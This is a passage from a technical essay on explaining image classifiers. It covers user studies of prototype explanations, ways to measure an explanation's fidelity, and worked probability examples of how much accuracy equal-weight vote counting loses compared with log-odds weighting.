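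People told correct predictions from incorrect ones about equally well with all three methods. Each method received 153 judgements, three from each of 51 people. The percentages correspond to 94 right judgements for keypoint counting, 93 for KMEx and 95 for PIP-Net, or 61 to 62%, where guessing would give about 50%. Keypoints made people more inclined to agree with predictions, so they accepted more of the correct ones but also more of the incorrect ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

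Wickstrøm and colleagues also asked participants whether they felt confident that they could make the right prediction from the explanation. Among people who disagreed with the model, confidence was higher with keypoints than with either alternative, and the researchers conclude that keypoints help people to correct the model confidently. They show the difference in a graph but don't report a significance test. The percentages imply that people disagreed with keypoint counting only 36 times, and that in nine of those cases the model was right, which makes greater confidence a drawback there.

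The study compared ways of drawing explanations, so it cannot show whether weights are harder to interpret than counts. Like keypoint counting, KMEx has no importance weights. PIP-Net does weight its patches, but it also differs from keypoint counting in its backbone and in how it finds and draws the evidence. People may have preferred the dots because they were small and precise, or because the matches were better.

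People also readily accept wrong predictions when the explanations don't use keypoints. The design came from HIVE, for which Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 people each. They tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two kinds of heatmap. One was GradCAM, a post-hoc saliency map, and the other was BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was right. In another, they saw explanations for four species and chose the correct one. The table gives the results for birds. The last column covers photographs that the model classified correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

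| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Incorrect predictions accepted | Right choice out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With all four methods, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. The ProtoPNet result is relevant to equal weighting because Kim and colleagues simplified the display after pilot studies, leaving out the model's weights and similarity scores. Participants saw only pairs of matching patches, which is closer to a list with equal weights than to ProtoPNet's own calculation. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people could not follow the model's procedure without the scores. That is a fair criticism of HIVE as a test of ProtoPNet. Still, people who saw the matches without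 numbers often believed wrong predictions, and because no group saw the weights, it is unknown whether they would have helped.

More recent prototype methods have not solved the problem. *EPIC* (2025), which uses prototypes to explain networks that are already trained, included a similar test. Participants recognised 44.7% of the wrong predictions on ImageNet and 29.4% on CUB-200.

### Checking the sum and noticing the mistake

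When a classifier predicts the wrong species, its arithmetic is usually correct. In the invented vote between three species, a reader who counts three matches for A and two for B has confirmed that A wins the vote, but the bird may still be a B. To notice the error, the reader has to find fault with a match or know something about birds that the program doesn't take into account. The participants in the keypoint study had little such knowledge, and they rated the matches behind wrong predictions almost as highly as those behind correct ones.

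Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with apartment prices, which everyone knows something about. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone and ignored how unusual the combination was, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the coefficients could easily have worked out what went wrong, but in the first experiment they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not see the coefficients. A repeat with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States gave the same result.

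The researchers suspected that the visible numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. Two further experiments support this. In one, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible coefficients disappeared. In the other, half of the 800 participants saw a red message about the unusual combination of rooms. People who could see the coefficients again did worse without the message, but there was no significant difference when it was shown.

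Seeing the calculation did not help with ordinary apartments either. People could forecast well what the visible two-feature formula would predict, but they followed it no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. On average, they would have made better estimates by accepting the predictions.

These formulas had unequal weights, so a count might distract people less. That is plausible but untested, and it would only remove a disadvantage, since readers would still need a reason to doubt the answer. Breaking a decision into parts could give them one by showing where the evidence conflicts. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested this with AI advice drawn from several kinds of data. People followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of cases when they saw only the overall recommendation, 63.1% when they saw separate advice for each kind of data, and 66.9% when written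 explanations were added to the separate advice. The AI was right in 75% of the trials, so people could also have improved their score by following it more often, without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

### An experiment that would isolate equal weighting

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared binary with graded explanations of the same decisions. In a related study, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted how an AI would classify a curve, using a heatmap shaded from low to high importance. The experiment varied how well the heatmap covered the part of the curve that decided the class, but not whether the heatmap was graded.

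An experimenter could isolate the effect of equal weighting with the same two classifiers that would be used to measure how much accuracy it loses. Both would have identical matches, but one would have equal weights in its final layer and the other would have fitted weights. Hiding a single model's weights would not be enough, because the reader's count would then differ from the sum the model computed. The experimenter would keep only photographs for which both layers choose the same species, much as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose apartments on which their formulas agreed. Half of those predictions should be wrong.

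One group of participants would see the matches and count them. Another would see each match with its weight, and a third would see a bar for each contribution. Comparing the last two would show whether people have trouble with unequal amounts in general or only with weights they must multiply. All groups would see the same number of parts for the chosen species and the runner-up. Repeating the test with four and eight parts would separate the effect of equal weights from the effect of a short list.

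Participants would first predict which species the model will choose, and then judge whether its choice is right. The score for the second task would be the share of correct predictions they accept minus the share of incorrect predictions they accept. An explanation that only makes people more willing to agree would raise both shares without improving the score. Some participants should be birdwatchers, who are more likely to know when a matching wing is weak evidence for a species.

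The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose people recognise 35% of wrong predictions with one display and 45% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter would need about 370 judgements of wrong predictions for each display, and more if each person makes several. The keypoint study had 76 or 77 for each method.

Choosing photographs on which the two layers agree leaves out the cases where the weights change the answer. A second set of photographs, on which only one of the layers is right, would show whether people gain more from a simpler explanation or from a more accurate model.

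## Fidelity, and to which model

A reader who counts the matches in a keypoint explanation repeats the calculation that chose the species. The explanation is therefore perfectly faithful to the decision rule, and nobody needs an experiment to confirm this. But it may still be a poor guide to the backbone that supplied the parts, or to the birds themselves.

The backbone describes every patch of a photograph with a long list of numbers, but the count keeps very little of this information. For each segment, the count records at most which species had the matching part, so two photographs with quite different tokens can produce the same votes. Some of the discarded information would have helped, since classifiers trained on the same frozen features detect differences between car models that keypoint counting misses.

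Short lists lose such differences even when the weights are unequal. In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) froze a convolutional backbone, summarised its features with 3,000 prototypes and fitted importance weights to them. With all the prototypes, the classifier correctly identified 87.8% of the photographs in CUB-200. Accuracy fell to 85.1% when they kept only the 50 prototypes with the highest weights for each species, to 77.5% with 20 and to 67.2% with 10. They concluded that the information separating the species is spread over many prototypes. Further training raised the accuracy of the ten-prototype version to 86.1%, but this changed the model rather than improving the description of the original.

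An explanation can also match a model and mislead about the world, because the model has learned the wrong thing. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out test posts. Their explanation attributed one decision to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An explanation that listed religious words would have suited the subject better but misdescribed the classifier.

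### What the keypoint count leaves unexplained

The program starts counting only after it has divided the bird into segments. Wickstrøm and colleagues treat how to find the foreground and segments as a setting to choose for each task. A different setting gives different keypoints and may change the winning class. Each version explains its own votes exactly, but its keypoints do not show why the program divided the bird that way.

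The votes also cannot show why a species is missing from the shortlist of prototypes, which the program draws up before the vote.

The count also doesn't show why two parts matched. Even in the version with named parts, the labels don't show what two beaks have in common or whether the similarity comes from the beaks.

A benchmark for related classifiers tests whether a match depends on its surroundings by altering only the pixels outside the highlighted part. Janusz and colleagues report that this lowered ProtoPNet's similarity scores by 23.7% and its accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2%. For their own model with a transformer backbone, the scores fell by only 0.07% and accuracy by 0.35 points. But its highlighted location moved almost as much as ProtoPNet's (20.3 against 24.0 on the benchmark's measure of displacement), so a stable score does not guarantee that the highlighted location produced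 it. Wickstrøm and colleagues did not run this test.

### The rate of agreement

When the explanation is a second, simpler model, the most direct measure of fidelity is the rate of agreement. This is the share of inputs for which the model $f$ and the explanation $g$ give the same answer:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } g(x) = f(x)}{\text{number of inputs}}$$

A counting classifier that explains its own decisions scores 100%, because $f$ and $g$ are the same thing.

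Suppose a network classifies 100 photographs and gets 90 right. A simplified version gives the same answer for 88 of those 90 and for 2 of the 10 mistakes, so the two agree 90% of the time. If the simplified version is right about the other 8 mistakes, its accuracy is 96%, higher than the network's. Accuracy therefore does not measure fidelity. The overall rate of agreement also hides a large difference: agreement is 98% where the network is right and only 20% where it is wrong. A person who uses the simplified version to learn why the network made a mistake will usually get reasons for an answer the network did not give.

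High agreement can also be easy to achieve. If a fault detector outputs "no fault" 95% of the time, a rule that always outputs "no fault" agrees with it 95% of the time. And two models can agree for different reasons, as Rudin's example of race and criminal history showed.

### Removing a part and watching the output

Another kind of measure tests the reasons an explanation gives. The experimenter removes each part from the image separately and records how much the class score falls. If the explanation is right about importance, removing the parts it rates highest should cause the largest falls.

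This is hard to do cleanly with photographs. An experimenter can cover a beak with a grey patch, but the network was not trained on birds with grey patches, so its score may change because the image is strange. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoided the problem in *FunnyBirds* by drawing artificial birds on a computer. Each bird has a beak (4 varieties), wings (6), feet (4), eyes (3) and a tail (9). That allows 2,592 combinations, of which they picked 50 at random as species. They rendered 50,000 images for training and 500 for testing, with varied backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a beak does not produce an unfamiliar kind of image. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

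Their single-deletion score compares two rankings of the five parts, one by stated importance and one by the fall in the output. The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 on average for unrelated ones. For $N$ images, the score is

$$SD = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

so it runs from 0 to 1, and random rankings get about 0.5. The table gives an invented example for one image, with two explanations of the same model. The graded one ranks the parts from 5 (most important) to 1, and the flat one only lists the parts that matter.

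| Part removed | Fall in the output | Graded importance | Flat list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 3.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Beak | 3.0 | 5 | 1 |
| Tail | 1.0 | 3 | 1 |
| Eyes | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Feet | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Rank correlation** | | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| **Single-deletion score** | | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The graded explanation ranks the wings and beak in the wrong order, and also the eyes and feet. The flat list leaves both pairs tied, so it loses less on them than the graded explanation does.

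Hesse and colleagues call the measured drops "ground truth" but note that removing one part at a time gives a complete account only if the model processes each part separately, which real networks generally do not. They still assume separate processing because most explanations also give each part its own importance.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of models and explanation methods, and all were weak on single deletion. They suggest that existing methods tend to find the important areas but don't reliably convey their relative importance. If that is right, the relative weights are the least trustworthy part of an explanation. Hesse and colleagues also acknowledge that the weak results could mean a set of separate importances is too simple to describe a network.

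Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, found an error in the published code that had given ProtoPNet an especially low score of 0.24. With the error fixed, the same model scored 0.75. The original score corresponds to an average rank correlation of −0.52, which would have meant that the stated importances were closer to a reversed order than to a random one.

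They also objected to how the benchmark converted ProtoPNet's explanations into importances. The benchmark drew a box around each match and assigned the whole box the highest similarity in it, multiplied by the weight. In one image, a box covered nearly the entire bird and gave the eyes an importance of 333, although they had 0 in the underlying similarity map. Using the maps instead of the boxes raised the measured fidelity again, to 0.83, even with the model's calculations unchanged.

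Janusz and colleagues compare the average FunnyBirds scores of three prototype models and report 0.73 for their own, 0.68 for InfoDisent and 0.48 for ProtoPNet. They still seem to be using the old ProtoPNet figure, since the scores from the faulty code average 0.48. The corrected scores average 0.69, or 0.74 with similarity maps, and the higher figure would put ProtoPNet level with their model.

Hesse and colleagues also checked ProtoPNet without using the deletion score. Of 1,000 patches the model highlighted in test images, only 510 showed a part that also appeared in the matching prototype, and 26.3% touched no part of the bird. ProtoPNet can therefore rank the parts fairly well and still show pairs of patches that make little sense to a reader.

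### What equal weights imply under this test

If a class's score is a true count of its matched parts, with equal weights, removing any matched part lowers the score by one point. For example, a classifier for artificial birds might recognise every part perfectly and give each species one point for each part it shares with the bird. No two species have the same combination of five parts, so the right species gets five points and every other species gets four or fewer. The classifier therefore never makes a mistake on a complete bird.

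Some parts still narrow down the species more than others. The 50 species share only three kinds of eyes, so seeing the eyes leaves about 17 candidates on average, while seeing one of the nine tails leaves between five and six. Equal weights describe the classifier exactly but do not reflect how informative eyes and tails are, and the classifier's accuracy would not reveal this mismatch.

A faithful explanation of this classifier cannot earn a high single-deletion score. Removing any part lowers the classifier's score by one, and the explanation gives every part the same importance, so both rankings consist entirely of ties and Spearman's correlation between them is undefined. If the program replaces the undefined value with 0, a perfectly faithful explanation gets 0.5, the same as a random one. A fairer test of equal weights would measure how far the drops in the classifier's score are from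 being equal.

Keypoint counting could fail even that test. In the invented vote between species A, B and C, the breast in the new photograph matched a breast of species B, while the belly resembled the same prototype part less closely and got no vote. If an experimenter removes the breast, the belly may take its place as the mutual nearest neighbour. B would then keep its vote, and the breast would seem to have no importance. The explanation is exact about which parts voted, but it does not predict what would happen without them.

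When activations are real-valued, as in QPM, equal weights imply less, because removing a part should lower the score by that part's activation, which varies between parts.

### Trading fidelity against complexity

Ribeiro and colleagues gave an early general formula for the choice between a faithful explanation and a simple one. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), explains a single decision of any classifier. It divides an image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the classifier's output for each altered image. It then fits a simple model to these outputs, giving more weight to images that remain close to the original. The explanation of an image $x$ is

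$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $G$ is the set of permitted explanations, and $\pi_x$ measures how close an altered image is to $x$. The first term, $\mathcal{L}$, is the unfaithfulness of $g$ in the neighbourhood of $x$. The second, $\Omega$, is its complexity. For a weighted sum, LIME measures unfaithfulness by the squared difference between the two outputs:

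$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $z$ is an altered image and $z'$ lists which patches are still visible in it.

Ribeiro and colleagues asked only for local fidelity, because a simple model that imitates a complex classifier everywhere is hard to find. A patch may matter a lot in one photograph but little in general.

They measure complexity by the number of nonzero weights, setting $\Omega$ to infinity if there are more than $K$ of them and to zero otherwise. In their example with photographs, $K$ is 10. This choice favors sparsity, because it penalizes the length of the list but not unequal weights. The formula allows other choices of $\Omega$, so a designer who thinks that unequal weights burden the reader can add a penalty for them.

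A small example shows how equal weighting worsens the first term. Suppose a class's output is 0.6 when only the beak is visible, 0.2 when only the wing is visible, 0.8 with both and 0 with neither, and that all four images count equally. An explanation with free weights uses 0.6 and 0.2 and has no error. If both weights must be equal, the best value is 0.4, which is off by 0.2 for each part alone and gives a total squared error of 0.08. The sum is still exactly right for the complete photograph, which is the one the reader sees, so the equal weights are wrong only about what the output would be with one of the parts removed.

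Free weights help only if the method estimates them well. On FunnyBirds, Hesse and colleagues found that LIME identified the relevant parts about as completely as Integrated Gradients, the best general-purpose method in their comparison, but did not produce meaningful importance scores.

### Turning weights into counting rules

Long before LIME, Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, converted the weights of a trained network into rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions are true". Each unit in their networks adds up its weighted inputs and becomes active if the sum exceeds a threshold, which they call the bias. They assumed every unit is either fully active or fully inactive, so an input contributes its whole weight or nothing.

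The method has six steps:

1. Cluster the weights entering each unit, so that similar weights are together.
2. Replace every weight in a cluster with the cluster's average.
3. Remove any cluster that cannot change whether the unit is active, or that no training example needs.
4. Keep the weights fixed and refit the biases, because the earlier steps may have changed when units become active.
5. Write each unit as a rule with a threshold and the remaining weights.
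6. Simplify the rule to a count where possible.

*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by Towell and Shavlik, gives the example of a unit with seven inputs and a bias of 10.9. Three of the weights, for inputs A, C and F, are close to 6 and average 6.1. The other four are close to 1 and average 1.1. If only one of the strong inputs is true, the sum is at most 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, which is below the bias. Two strong inputs alone give 12.2, which is above it. The four weak inputs can never decide the outcome, so the method removes them, leaving the rule "at least 2 of A, C and F".

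In this case equal weighting loses no fidelity, as a reader can prove with a few additions. The weights within the strong cluster differed too little to matter. The weak inputs could have been decisive if the bias had been lower, so whether it is safe to make unequal weights equal depends on the threshold as well as the weights.

A rule whose clusters have different weights may need several counting rules to replace it. Towell and Shavlik give a rule in which each true condition among B, C, D and E adds 5.1, each among X, Y and Z adds 3.5, and the total must exceed 10. Three counting rules can replace it. The unit is active if at least two of the first group are true, if one of the first and two of the second are true, or if all three of the second are true. If the replacement would take more than five rules, the method keeps the weights.

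Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two DNA problems. The first was to recognise promoters, short sequences where the cell starts to read a gene, in a set of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. The second was to find splice junctions, where the cell cuts superfluous DNA out of the sequence used to make a protein. This problem had three possible answers, and they used 1,000 of the 3,190 available examples. They built each network from rules in the biological literature and then trained it. The rules alone classified 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples correctly.

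On new examples, the extracted rules were about as accurate as the networks. The difference was not significant for promoters, and the rules did slightly better on splice junctions. The table shows how often the rules and the networks agreed on the training examples. The Subset method, used for comparison, searches for combinations of inputs that are sufficient to activate a unit and writes each one as a separate rule.

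| | Overall agreement | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions, M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Splice junctions, Subset | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Promoters, M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Promoters, Subset | 87% | 90% | 24% |

M-of-N rules agreed with the networks more often overall but less often when the networks were wrong. The figure of 10% must be based on very few cases, because the networks made hardly any mistakes on the promoter examples used in training. Still, the pattern is the same for both problems. For promoters there are only two possible answers, so a rule that disagrees with a wrong network is right. Towell and Shavlik think the method improves on some networks because it removes small weights that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. This helps accuracy but hurts fidelity, since someone investigating one of the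 network's errors would find that the rules usually don't make it.

The rules were also more complex than the method's name suggests. Of the eight final rules for the two sites where a protein binds to a promoter, five kept unequal weights, two were counts and one required an exact pattern. Even so, they replaced a network with 3,000 connections, while Subset needed 322 rules for the same problem. Using equal weights within a few groups and different weights between groups was a workable compromise.

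Towell and Shavlik also tested their method on an artificial problem where the correct rule was known. Cartoon figures belonged to a class if exactly two of six statements about them were true, such as "is smiling" or "has a red jacket". A rule that counts true statements can express this as "at least two and not at least three". Whenever the method learned to classify all the figures, it recovered the correct rule. The DNA results can't be checked this way. The trained networks ignored the biologists' rules about the twist of the DNA helix, and Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the twist matters less than biologists had supposed. Other learning methods also made little use of those rules, so the extraction probably did not cause this result. But the 106 sequences only show that the networks could classify them without using the twist, and the cell may still depend on it.

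The method is also hard to apply to an image backbone because it needs a network built from meaningful rules, whose units keep their meaning during training. A vision transformer's features have no assigned meanings to begin with.

### Whether a simpler model answers the demand

An engineer can keep a network and use M-of-N rules to explain it, or discard the network and use the rules to make decisions. In the second case, the rules' agreement with the network no longer matters. Rudin argues for the second course when the stakes are high. If people keep the original model, they have two models to check for faults instead of one, and the simpler model describes decisions made by the other. Rudin would call such approximations summaries of predictions rather than explanations. Replacing the original model need not reduce accuracy. According to Rudin, a model with three rules about age and past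 crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system that requires more than 130 factors.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends explanations that come from a second model. Critics object that such a model uses a different procedure from the original and sometimes gives a different answer, so it offers a rationalisation instead of a reason. Fleisher replies that scientists gain understanding from idealised models that also misrepresent their subject, so an approximation can help people understand a classifier without perfect fidelity or a similar algorithm. Fleisher also notes that many developers consider deep networks much more accurate in tasks such as visual recognition, where replacing them would sacrifice that accuracy. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also points out that science has not traditionally demanded strict fidelity to the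 truth, but wants to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

The comparison with science shows that an inexact explanation can still be useful. Whether a particular explanation is good enough depends on where its inaccuracies fall. Removing the four weak inputs in the worked example was a harmless idealisation, because they could never change the answer. Agreement of only 31% on the network's mistakes is more serious. It may not matter to a biologist who wants to know what a splice junction generally looks like, but someone contesting a wrong decision needs an account of that decision.

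Rudin's position is stronger for such a person, provided the simple model itself makes the decisions. Keypoint counting only partly meets this condition, because an opaque backbone still determines the matches.

The keypoints would meet the condition even less if an organisation displayed them as the explanation for a more accurate classifier. ViT-NeT, for example, classifies 91.6% of the photographs in CUB-200 correctly and keypoint counting 82.2%, so the two must disagree on at least 9.4% of the photographs. On Stanford Cars, they must disagree on at least 48.8%. In those cases, the keypoints would support a class that the classifier had not chosen.

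## What equal weighting costs, worked out in numbers

In a simplified case, a few multiplications give the exact loss from equal weighting. The accuracy of keypoint counting does not show how large that loss is.

Suppose a program must decide which of two equally common species a bird belongs to, and each part of the bird votes for one of them. Part $i$ votes for the right species with probability $p_i$, its reliability, which is the same for both species. Given the bird's species, the votes are independent, so an error by one part doesn't change the probability of an error by another.

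### The best weight for a vote

Let $V_A$ be the parts that vote for species A and $V_B$ the parts that vote for B. If the bird is an A, the parts in $V_A$ are right and those in $V_B$ are wrong, so the probability of these votes is

$$P(\text{votes}\mid A)=\prod_{i\in V_A}p_i\;\prod_{i\in V_B}(1-p_i)$$

If the bird is a B, $p_i$ and $1-p_i$ change places. The species are equally common, so by Bayes' rule the odds of A against B are the ratio of the two probabilities. Its logarithm is

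$$\log\frac{P(A\mid\text{votes})}{P(B\mid\text{votes})}=\sum_{i\in V_A}w_i-\sum_{i\in V_B}w_i,\qquad w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The program should choose A when this difference is positive and B when it is negative. This rule picks the more probable species for every combination of votes, so no other rule is right more often.

The theorem is usually credited to Nitzan and Paroush (1982, *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*) and to Shapley and Grofman (1984, *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*). Both pairs were interested in committees, and Shapley and Grofman learned after proving the theorem that engineers already knew it from pattern recognition. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) points out that the rule is also the same as naive Bayes, a standard classifier that treats its features as independent.

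With natural logarithms, a part that is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, more than five times as much. A part that is right half the time gets 0. If one species is more common, the program adds a constant in that species' favour, but the weights stay the same. Each weight depends only on the part's own reliability, so adding or removing other parts does not change it.

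When the parts are equally reliable, their weights are equal and a plain count is the best rule. A count can also be best when the reliabilities differ a little. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, three voters have reliabilities of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.70. Their log-odds weights are unequal, but any two voters outweigh the third, so weighting and counting always give the same answer. If the first voter's reliability falls to 0.55, the third voter outweighs the other two together. Following the third voter alone gives the right answer 70% of the time, compared with 67.3% for a majority vote.

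### Two birds with five parts

Suppose the beak has a reliability of 0.9 and the crown, throat, wing and belly each have 0.6. The four weaker parts have a combined weight of 1.62, less than the beak's 2.20. The best rule therefore follows the beak even when the other four all indicate a different answer, and it is right 90% of the time.

A count needs at least three right votes. If the beak is right, at least two of the other four must be right too, which has a probability of 0.8208. If the beak is wrong, at least three of them must be right, which has a probability of 0.4752. The count is therefore right with probability

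$$0.9\times0.8208+0.1\times0.4752=0.786$$

Equal weighting loses 11.4 percentage points here. A reader who looked only at the beak would do better than one who weighted all five parts equally.

The cost depends on how far the beak stands out. In the table, the other four parts keep a reliability of 0.6.

| Reliability of the beak | Best rule | Best rule is right | Count is right |
|---|---|---|---|
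| 60% | count | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| 70% | beak and any other part, or all four others | 72.1% | 71.7% |
| 80% | beak and any other part, or all four others | 80.5% | 75.2% |
| 90% | beak alone | 90.0% | 78.6% |
| 100% | beak alone | 100.0% | 82.1% |

The count is the best rule until the beak's reliability reaches about 69%. From about 84%, the beak outweighs all the others combined. Even with a perfectly reliable beak, the count is right only 82.1% of the time, because it is still wrong whenever at least three of the others are wrong.

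Now suppose the parts are closer in accuracy: 0.75 for the beak, 0.70 for the crown, 0.65 for the throat, and 0.60 each for the wing and belly. Adding up the probabilities of all patterns with at least three right votes shows that the count is right 78.2% of the time, which is better than the 75% from following the beak alone.

*Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives a short proof of the theorem that pairs each pattern of right and wrong votes with its opposite. The same pairing helps in finding the accuracy of the best weights. Any rule that treats the two species alike gets exactly one pattern in each pair right, and the best rule chooses the more probable one. The log-odds weights and the count choose differently in only two of the 16 pairs.

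| Weights are right, count is wrong | Probability | Count is right, weights are wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only beak and crown are right | 0.02940 | Only throat, wing and belly are right | 0.01755 |
| Only beak and throat are right | 0.02340 | Only crown, wing and belly are right | 0.02205 |

Importance weighting gains 0.0528 in accuracy on some birds and loses 0.0396 on others, a net gain of 0.0132. Its accuracy is therefore 0.79515, or 79.5%, and equal weighting is only 1.3 points less accurate. The two rules give different answers for 9.2% of the birds, and importance weighting is correct for 57% of those.

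A reader could apply the better rule without logarithms, because giving the parts 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 points produces the same decision for every combination of votes. Shapley and Grofman note that many sets of weights are usually equivalent. In their own five-voter example, two voters have a reliability of 0.9 and three have 0.6. The majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the two best voters alone. With 3 points for each of the best voters and 1 for each of the others, the group is right 92.7% of the time. The two best voters decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't.

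Only data can show how often parts are as unequal as in the first example. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) compares two extreme rules, following the best voter and taking a simple majority, when the voters' reliabilities are drawn at random under certain assumptions. Following the best voter is optimal far more often, especially on large panels. But this result does not measure how much accuracy the majority loses when it is not optimal, and in the second example it loses very little.

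### More than two species

With $c$ species, a wrong vote can go to any of $c-1$ others. Kuncheva and Rodríguez (2012), in *A weighted voting framework for classifiers ensembles*, extend the derivation to this case. If each part spreads its errors evenly over the wrong species, the best weight is

$$w_i=\log\frac{(c-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Equally reliable parts again deserve equal weights, but only if the errors are spread evenly as well.

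The factor $c-1$ adds the same amount to every weight, which makes the weights proportionally closer. With 200 species, a part that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.49, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 5.70. Two weaker parts that agree now outweigh the beak, because they would rarely pick the same wrong species out of 199 by chance.

Equal weighting would therefore do little harm on CUB-200 if errors really were spread evenly. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same weights for combining several language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. It ensures an even spread of errors by shuffling the answer labels, which is harmless because the letters A to D mean nothing. Shuffling the names of birds would not help, because a misread beak tends to produce a vote for a species with a similar beak. If all the errors go to one look-alike,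 the choice is effectively between two species, and the weights return to 2.20 and 0.41.

A part's usefulness also varies from one pair of species to another. Suppose species B has a long beak, while A and C have the same short one. The program reads beak length correctly 90% of the time. The beak then separates A from B well but cannot separate A from C. Similarly, C has a barred wing, and A and B have the same plain one. The tail is a weak clue for every pair. As in keypoint counting, each part must vote for one species, so a part that cannot separate a pair votes at random.

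| Pair | Beak | Wing | Tail | Best rule | Best rule is right | Count is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | follow the beak | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| A or C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | follow the wing | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| B or C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | count | 91.8% | 91.8% |

Giving each part one weight that applies to all species does not recover the lost 15 points on every pair. To separate A from B as well as possible, the beak must outweigh the wing and tail together. To separate A from C as well as possible, the wing must outweigh the beak and tail together. No set of weights can meet both conditions. Following the beak everywhere raises accuracy on the first pair to 90% but lowers it on the second to 50%. Averaged over the three pairs, no shared weights do better than the plain count, which is right 80.6% of the time. Choosing the best rule for each pair gives 90.6%.

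The program only needs to store how probable each reading of a part is for each species, not a separate weight for every pair of species. A beak that looks long adds $\log 0.9=-0.11$ to the score of B and $\log 0.1=-2.30$ to the scores of A and C. The difference is 2.20 between A and B but zero between A and C, because this reading is equally probable for both.

Models such as QPM partly remedy this, because a part on both species' lists cancels out instead of adding a random vote. In this example, cancellation combined with a larger shared weight for the beak and wing than for the tail would recover the whole loss. But cancellation can only give a part its full weight or none. If the beaks of A and C differed slightly, so that the beak was right 60% of the time, its best weight would be 0.41 for that pair, compared with 2.20 for A and B.

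Kuncheva and Rodríguez compare four rules that allow for increasingly specific differences between voters. For five parts and 200 species, the number of values to estimate, including each species' frequency where the rule uses it, rises steeply across the rules.

| What the rule takes into account | Values to estimate | Average accuracy on 73 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of votes only | 0 | 83.01% |
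| Reliability of each voter | 205 | 83.03% |
| Reliability of each voter for each class | 1,005 | 82.64% |
| How often each voter confuses each class with each other class | 200,200 | 83.04% |

The accuracies come from a test with 100 decision trees as voters and mostly far fewer than 200 classes. All the trees learned from random samples of the same data, so they were probably about equally reliable, which left little for weighting to correct. On some datasets, the rules differed much more than they did on average. On a vowel dataset with 11 classes, the first three rules were right 80.4% of the time and the fourth 85.3%. Accuracy there improved only when the rule used which vowels each tree confused, not just how reliable the tree was overall. On a heart dataset with only 123 examples, the count reached 93.2% and the fourth rule 84.3%, possibly because so few examples gave poor estimates.

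### Ties and coarse scores

A vote between two species can tie only if the number of votes is even. With eight parts of reliability 0.7, the vote is 4–4 for 13.6% of the birds. If the program breaks ties at random, it is right 87.4% of the time, exactly as often as with seven parts, so the eighth part makes the explanation longer without improving accuracy.

With three or more species, an odd number of votes can also tie, for example at 2–2–1. Suppose eight parts each vote for the right species half the time and for each of two look-alikes a quarter of the time. The top two species tie, at 3–3–2 or 4–4–0, for about 21% of the birds. Log-odds weights produce ties less often because different combinations of parts usually have different totals.

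Equal weighting also makes the result coarser. Five votes between two species can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and the same split can cover cases of very different strength. For the bird whose beak has a reliability of 0.9 and whose other parts have 0.6, the majority in a 4–1 vote has a 95% probability of being right if it includes the beak, but only 36% if the beak is the one vote against. A reader who takes 4–1 as strong evidence will be badly misled in the second case.

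### Margins and confidence

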